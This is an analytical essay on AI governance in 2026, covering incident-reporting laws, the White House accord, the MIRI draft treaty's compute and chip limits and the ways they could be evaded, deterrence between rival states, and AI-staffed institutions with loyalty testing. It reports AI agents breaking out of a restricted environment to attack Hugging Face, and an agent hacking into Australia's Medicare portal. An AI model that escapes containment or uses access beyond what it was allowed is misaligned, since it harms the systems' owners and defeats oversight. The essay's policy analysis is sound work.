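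Reporting deadlines would have helped only modestly in the Australian case. If a law like New York's had required OpenAI to inform the Australian government within 72 hours of 12 August, the government would have heard 26 days sooner, but the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would still have passed. A 15-day deadline like California's would have saved 14 days. Rules written for catastrophes can also miss minor failures that give early warning of them. The breach might not have counted as an incident under California's law, because its definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and otherwise applies mainly to harm or deception linked to a catastrophic risk.

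### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord imposes no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing.

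CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by then too. If the companies meet these dates, the first auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, which is faster than most legislatures could have managed.

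The accord could fill a gap, because California's law does not require an outside audit. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can leave the accord at any time. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) similarly describes a government that increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. The signatories did acknowledge in the text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

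### Attempts to write stronger rules

Congress has not yet given the federal government the main power missing from American law, which is the power to block the release of unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would do this and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The bill would also override state AI laws, so the states could not step in if the federal agency proved weak or reluctant.

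The conflict between federal and state AI rules in the United States has lasted more than a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 two House members from opposite parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which in its original form would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors announced a change that would let state laws that are more protective remain in force.

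The White House has also opposed rules proposed by its own party. In February it told the leader of Utah's senate that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. One local contest is weak evidence about what voters think of AI, but supporting the bill did not prevent him from winning.

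US legislators from both parties have suggested measures that include compulsory off switches and a ban on superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

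From January, the Democratic majorities in the House and Senate can hold hearings and demand documents, which would reduce the government's reliance on the information companies volunteer. Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. After the incidents on government websites, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

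Australia is moving faster. Its government set up a taskforce within days of announcing the Medicare breach, and plans to pass an AI safety law in early 2027 that would make developers responsible for what their agents do. The taskforce is also considering whether OpenAI broke existing law, though officials initially thought this unlikely. Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when a company asks an agent a harmless question and the agent hacks into a system to find the answer.

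### A quick response with little power behind it

These events can be read as support for trusting existing institutions. Within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, two leading companies had paused some of their work, OpenAI had searched its records and warned more than 100 organisations, outside evaluators had found flaws, and voters had made AI a major election issue. Governments took far longer to regulate cars and industrial chemicals. Many of the failures were also ordinary ones that people can fix without understanding how an AI system works. For example, an email sat unread, and officials did not think to call their own AI safety institute.

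The case against institutions being able to keep control is that almost every useful step depended on the companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, chose when to report it, and decided to stop training and later to resume it. Only the European Commission had clear power to take a dangerous model off a large market, and its authority over models still in development is doubtful. This arrangement worked as well as it did partly because the companies lost little by stopping and wanted to repair their reputations. If stopping had meant losing the lead for good, nobody in the United States could readily have compelled them to do it.

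The second view seems stronger on control, because a government that can only ask a company to stop cannot direct what the company builds. The first is right that many of the defects can be fixed, but they have to be fixed in time. METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months for more recent models. At that pace, it would have grown by about 60 percent in the 83 days before OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach. If Australia's new law passes on schedule, the length will have roughly quadrupled by then since the agent entered the portal.

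## An international limit on AI capability

The laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly govern how companies test, report on and sell powerful AI models. None forbids building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some people want governments to ban it so that nobody has to control it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on US and British bills to ban it. A national ban would not stop developers in other countries, so its leading advocates also want an international agreement.

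### Stopping before the danger is visible

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban well before the incidents of 2026. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he wrote with colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It would ban abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as improving other AI systems at machine speed or breaking out of a restricted computing environment. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now and not wait for another "warning shot". During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, so developers may already have built systems with one of the abilities the plan would ban.

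In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes banning AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. The ban would still allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, because it can't do much else. He wants hard national and international limits on computation, with security features in the hardware to verify them.

Keep The Future Human compares such limits with those that governments have set on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of people. Those limits have mostly held. One exception came in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should do this yet. A violation of that kind does limited harm, but one superintelligence might be enough to end human control.

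The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, a figure that reflects opinion because nobody can measure such a risk. They want governments to stop AI development well before it becomes dangerous, because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it. Stopping late would also make enforcement harder, because few companies can train a leading model, but anyone with a copy of a dangerous one and enough chips can run it.

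### What the treaty would limit

The MIRI draft limits the number of operations used to train a model, because a treaty can't limit an ability that nobody can predict. An operation is a single step of arithmetic performed by a computer.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
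| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with a few possible exceptions |

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. Their ban would therefore begin slightly below the amount of computation companies had already used to train models. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train one further.

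The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, because it obliged Britain, the United States and Japan to scrap dozens of large warships. But it did not limit the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. A limit on AI capability would give developers the same reason to train many models just under the limit and combine them.

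Some ways of combining models could escape a simple count of computation. A company might use a large model to write the training data for a small one, then report only the computation used to train the small one. An appendix to Keep The Future Human proposes counting every earlier computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of other models that supplied its data. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. This closes the loophole in principle, but inspectors would need records of where all the data came from.

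The draft also restricts chips. Anyone with a linked set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Companies could keep their data centres and rent them out for permitted work.

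Finally, governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would help someone evade inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and they would exempt uses such as self-driving cars.

### Who would inspect, and what they could find

The United States and China would run the treaty together at first, through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body led by a director-general would do the daily work. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The two countries would also keep spying on each other, since neither would rely on a shared agency alone. This arrangement suits two governments that don't trust each other, but either could obstruct the other's harmless projects for commercial advantage.

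Large data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100 chips and their cooling use around 140 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres a tenth of that size. They are unsure about clusters of a thousand chips, and expect clusters of fewer than a hundred to be quite difficult to find.

That uncertainty is a serious gap. By their own figures, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a thousand could do it in about twelve days. A violator could therefore break the central rule with a cluster that inspectors might never find. Going far beyond the limit would be harder to hide, because a run of 10²⁶ operations on the same thousand chips would take more than three years. In that time, an employee might talk or an official might ask about the electricity.

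Governments could also trace chips through sales records and interviews with technicians, and they could reward whistleblowers. Since a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Chips might eventually have built-in mechanisms that report how they are used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a state.

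Inspections also depend on governments being willing to demand them. The draft partly models its surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand one at short notice. No member used that power in the convention's first 25 years, although several accused others of cheating. Demanding an inspection is a public accusation, and a government that does so without being certain risks embarrassment and retaliation.

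### How better algorithms erode the limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of *f* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *f* years. The table compares that estimate with two other rates. One is a sixfold yearly fall, which is only an assumption about faster progress. The other is a much slower fall that a successful research ban might achieve.

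| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to fall tenfold | Years to fall a hundredfold | Years until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.6 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The MIRI ban begins at a hundred times the level where monitoring starts, so the hundredfold column shows how long the thresholds would remain useful if nobody changed them. After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a developer could, without telling anyone, train a model as capable as those the treaty had originally banned. Training it would take 16 H100s one week instead of two years.

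The draft dates from November 2025, and its numerical limits already restrict AI capability less than they did then. If the threefold yearly trend has continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 can produce about as capable a model as 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations could in August 2025. That is more than DeepSeek used for the model that Scher and colleagues thought too close to the frontier.

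The technical body could lower the thresholds in response, but not indefinitely. At the threefold rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall below a single H100 within three years, and eventually it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and don't think anyone should. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as hardware. The approved list of methods and the monitoring of medium-sized runs would help inspectors notice progress that happened despite these restrictions.

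These adjustments might not keep up with a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size would make the limits much weaker before anyone knew they needed changing.

The voting rules make the problem worse. In an emergency, the director-general could lower a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either refused, the limit would loosen by itself. A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the thresholds by a fixed factor each year unless both countries agreed to stop.

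Research done by AI is harder to control than research done by people. Governments can interview a few thousand scientists, but a company could use permitted chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model that work on algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 suggest that AI may be close to this point. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need much more intrusive inspections than those in the 2025 draft.

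### What nuclear inspectors can count

Advocates of an international limit often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but nuclear facilities are easier to monitor than AI capability.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount that worries inspectors | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | Falls as algorithms improve |
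| Physical traces | Radioactive particles, and shock waves from tests | Heat and electricity use, much like any other data centre |
| Making another | Needs the same amount of material again | Needs only a copy of the file |

Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the amount changes little, so the IAEA can weigh a country's stock and check whether enough for a bomb is missing. Chips can also be counted, but each year the count is a less reliable measure of what their owner can do. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and find traces of uranium years after someone enriched it, but a training run leaves no traces in the air or soil.

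AI inspectors would have a narrower supply chain to monitor than nuclear inspectors do. Many countries have uranium deposits, but one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most AI chips. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because most states don't recognise it as a country, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a separate agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

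Nuclear controls have kept weapons from spreading to dozens of countries. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers. They might not get the chance to strengthen an AI treaty after a similar failure. Scher and colleagues consider even one unauthorised superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so their treaty would have to perform much better than the nuclear one.

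The ban on research is closer to biological arms control, which has a worse record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments grasped the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspections, so a treaty with strong ones might do better. But the Soviet case weakens the hope that someone will always reveal a secret that thousands of people know.

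### What would follow a breach

The draft treaty would require a country that discovered an illegal training run on its territory to stop it and report it. If a state refused to comply, members would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the project by other means. A dispute procedure is meant to keep them from doing so by mistake. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. The draft also requires chips to be gathered in known places, partly because this makes them easier to disable.

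These penalties would probably work on a small country. If China or the United States cheated, the other could not count on the council, which acts only by consensus, and would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and leaving the treaty. Great powers would face the same problem with any nuclear agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept their agreements because each expected the other to build more weapons if it cheated, and neither could win quickly by cheating. A state that thought superintelligence would give it lasting dominance would care much less about how the other side responded.

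Deciding when to lift the ban would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have been successfully solving alignment problems for years, experts agree on a method, and a globally monitored project can build the first superintelligence. This could take decades. They don't specify how much agreement would be enough, and any exact rule written now might be wrong. Under the council's rules, either country alone could keep the ban in place, which protects against a hasty decision but could tempt an impatient government to withdraw.

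### Why governments race

Governments might agree that a halt would be best and still race. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 20, and a joint halt is worth 60. If both race, each wins half the time. Suppose also that superintelligence may kill everyone, whoever builds it. With two different estimates of that risk, the values to each state are:

| Chance of catastrophe | Race while the rival halts | Both halt | Both race | Halt while the rival races |
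|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 60 | 54 | 18 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the states' problem changes when the risk passes 40 percent. At a lower risk, such as 10 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between people and AI, so they would need inspections and penalties. At a higher risk, such as 50 percent, neither would want to race as long as the other had stopped, so each would mainly need reassurance.

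Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. The example supports their claim, but it also shows why leaders who believed that figure might sign the treaty and cheat. The treaty would be much more stable if leaders came to think that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would then have nothing to gain by building one first. Evidence about alignment could therefore strengthen a treaty as much as better inspections.

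A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why a rival might strike first

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, lists four ways the AI race could end. The competitors could stop by agreement or under outside pressure, one could win and stop the rest, they could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre thinks rivals would feel threatened whether or not the leader could control its AI, because an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone and a controlled one would still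 endanger the leader's enemies. Nuclear-armed governments might then attack laboratories or chip factories pre-emptively.

Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, has applied Fearon's theory of war to this situation. He thinks a state that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain an advantage so large that no other country could hold it to its promises. This commitment problem, which could also arise between people and AI, might lead rival governments to prefer a war now.

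Secrecy adds to the danger Delaney describes. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or what the resulting models can do. More openness would probably help, although he accepts it could alarm a government that was behind. He hopes reliable lie detection might eventually let leaders prove their intentions, or that a country could build AI that would refuse to help it dominate others.

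In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each would be destroyed in return. Similarly, they argue, no state would make a bid for dominance through AI if it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

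They recommend that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities, to keep such a contest from becoming a general war. They also want governments to keep chips and dangerous models out of the hands of terrorists. Their plan requires no trust and, in their view, partly describes how states would already behave, so it appeals to people who think a treaty is unrealistic.

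Critics, including the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the nuclear comparison works. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a bid for AI dominance could look like ordinary commercial research. If governments act too early, they will attack harmless projects, and if they act too late, a rival may already have the advantage. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a state can rebuild a data centre and may have copied its models elsewhere. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide and scatter its chips, which makes its next project harder to detect.

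These criticisms grow stronger as the compute needed for a dangerous project falls. Sabotage can work while such a project needs a very large data centre, but not once it fits in an office. Deterrence therefore depends on many of the same conditions as a treaty, such as known chip locations and slow algorithmic progress. It seems more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one.

States might also do nothing. Suppose a government would lose 80 percent of what it values if its rival gained dominance, and 30 percent if it struck first. A strike that was sure to work would be worthwhile only if the chance of the rival's dominance exceeded 37.5 percent. If the strike would merely halve that chance, the threshold would rise to 75 percent. A government that was unsure how close its rival was, or whether superintelligence was possible at all, would probably wait.

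Past cases partly support this objection. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. But nuclear weapons spread slowly and gave China no means of disarming the United States. If leaders expected permanent defeat within months, they might accept risks that earlier governments refused. Delaney's argument therefore depends more on what leaders believe about superintelligence than on whether those beliefs are true.

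### Power, lost benefits and definitions

Such a treaty would give governments considerable power. They would know where every large group of chips was, approve scientific projects and question researchers. China and the United States could also write exceptions that suited their own companies or armies. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that the alternative is worse. They think that without a treaty, a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

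That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. It is less persuasive if progress is about to stall, because people would then have accepted the surveillance for nothing. Courts, published rules and a legislature's right to see the inspectors' reports would reduce the danger of abuse. They wouldn't remove it in a country where courts obey the government, such as China, which would be one of the two states in charge.

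The treaty could also delay great benefits. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* responds that people could still build many other kinds of AI, including scientific tools. But some discoveries might need the general systems that the treaty bans. How long a delay is acceptable depends on the size of the risk and on what superintelligence would achieve. Suppose superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive, an expected loss of 800 million lives. Suppose also that a safe one would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths. A halt that removed the whole risk would save more of these lives than it lost if it were shorter than about 27 years. If it removed only half the risk, it would have to be shorter than about 13 years.

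The calculation omits future generations, and including them would favour a longer halt if extinction is possible. It also omits the chance that a treaty fails and leaves the least careful developers in the lead, and including that would favour a shorter halt or none. Advocates of a long halt therefore have to believe that the extra years would make superintelligence much safer. People who think researchers learn about safety mainly by building more capable systems dispute this.

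Definitions are a weakness that better drafting can't fully fix. The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the draft treats every unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build one. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and could even cover a spelling checker. A narrower definition might encourage developers to invent a new kind of AI that falls outside it.

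Limits on training also barely restrict how people use a model afterwards. The draft's list of methods for creating models leaves out techniques that don't change the model, such as giving it better instructions. Companies could also run more copies together. The 1,200 agents that cooperated in July 2026 did things that none of them could have done alone, and a limit on training would not have reduced their number. The draft's monitoring of chips could help if inspectors are allowed to ask what the chips are running, but owners and users would resist such close scrutiny.

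### Diplomacy in December 2026

No government with leading AI companies has offered to negotiate anything like the MIRI treaty. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would be "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November".

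The talks have modest aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they agreed AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. Such a rule could prevent some accidents, but it would be hard to verify and would not limit how capable AI becomes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency as saying Xi wanted the two countries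 to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent described America's lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and would not allow it. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

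More governments at the United Nations want limits on AI, but those with the most advanced AI do not. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The same week, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

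The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A UN envoy told the meeting that rich countries had about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while the poorest had six. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* says he wants independent oversight to support the framework.

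Countries without leading AI companies have some leverage. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Aguirre similarly wants every country to exclude companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. A large group of countries could do this without waiting for the United States and China, and the excluded companies would lose substantial income. Like the EU's AI Act, though, a market ban would hardly affect models that companies kept for their own use.

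Scher and colleagues expected a treaty to begin with small steps such as sharing information and building confidence. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are steps of this kind. Negotiators took a similar route with nuclear tests. In 1963 they banned the explosions they could detect from a distance, which left out most underground ones. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit came into force only sixteen years later, in 1990, after they had settled how to verify it. If the computation needed to train a given AI model kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than 40 million in that time.

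## Institutions meant to last, and who would control them

A treaty limiting AI, or any other arrangement for keeping control of it, would have to outlive the governments that made it. Few institutions last that long. The Republic of Venice survived for about 1,100 years, until 1797, but most states and constitutions fall much sooner. An institution staffed by AI systems might in theory outlast any of these, but people would then depend on those systems staying loyal and on whoever gave them orders.

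### Why institutions decay

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines why past governments did not last. Some fell to invaders. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's planned thousand-year empire lasted twelve years. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

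Leaders also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Aging may have less effect on how long rulers stay in power, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age. New technology can change what people believe, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread. Soldiers or officials may also turn on the government they serve.

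An institution can also survive but stop serving its original purpose. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young married craftsmen for two hundred years. Apprenticeships declined, few borrowers met his terms, and the managers found other uses for the money. The funds lasted the full two centuries and grew to several million dollars, but for much of that time they did not do what Franklin had wanted.

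### How AI could preserve a goal

Franklin's will gave no guidance on questions he had never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an institution's goal in an AI system that has discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could ask the system what the founders would have wanted. Computers can protect the stored data by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each of five copies independently had a 1 percent chance of an error at a given place in the data, the majority would be wrong at that place about once in 100,000 times. With copies on several continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

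The institution would also need staff to act on the goal. AI staff would not age or need successors, but they would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. For a hard decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers. It could frequently reset AI workers that did routine jobs. Where a job required long experience, less experienced systems could supervise the worker and test its loyalty. If the copies still disagreed on a question, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no unfamiliar question ever arose.

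The copies share weaknesses, so they could all fail together, for example if a clever but mistaken argument persuaded them all. Giving the copies different briefings helps only if some of the briefings lead to a different answer. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate drift in its goals, but concede they cannot identify and rule out every possible cause.

Finally, the institution would have to be secure against everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest. Its AI staff would do every essential job, so a strike or mutiny could not bring it down, and it could watch anyone who might be dangerous. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher for every person on Earth would have cost roughly $700 trillion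 a year, about seven times what the world produced. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

### What the claim of lasting stability requires

On this basis, Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A 90 percent chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million, which is too low for anyone to verify in advance. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are most confident about one that stays on Earth and is willing to give up growth and new technology.

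Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people have learned to align AI of roughly human ability. They expect this to be easier than the usual alignment problem, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and study its own for as long as it liked. That is plausible once the institution is dominant, but people would first have to survive the race to that point. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment failed, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, so their argument cannot show that people could control misaligned AI.

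It also works much less well on AI far more capable than the testers, because loyalty tests are most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. The institution could try to move up in small steps, with several fast testers checking each slightly stronger system, but nobody knows how far this would work. It might have to ban AI more capable than its own, and so could end up depending on a permanent ban on the superintelligence it was built to control.

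Even an institution that lasts as intended might not keep people in control. *AGI and Lock-in* is partly a warning about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are fixed for a very long time. If AI staff faithfully carried out the founders' wishes and no later vote could alter them, the system would eventually be aligned with people long dead. Human control would survive only in another version that Finnveden and colleagues consider, in which the institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting.

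### One authority over the whole world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. This body can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. It could leave most decisions to local communities if it kept the final say.

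The great advantage of a singleton is that it could end arms races, including races to build dangerous AI. But if it went bad, nobody outside could correct it. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, people can leave, rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. East Germany had to build a wall to keep its people from leaving for the West, and the state collapsed within a year of opening it. A bad world government would have no such neighbour. Bostrom suggests a good singleton could maintain different societies within it to reduce this danger, but a bad one would have little reason to do so. He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

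Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason why people might want one. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys, by default, whatever civilisation invents it. Nuclear weapons need material that is hard to make, but if anyone could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, governments could hardly have kept the secret or removed the ingredients, and many cities might have been destroyed.

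His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very different motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Superintelligence could be a technology that makes devastation this likely, particularly if better algorithms eventually let people build it on ordinary computers.

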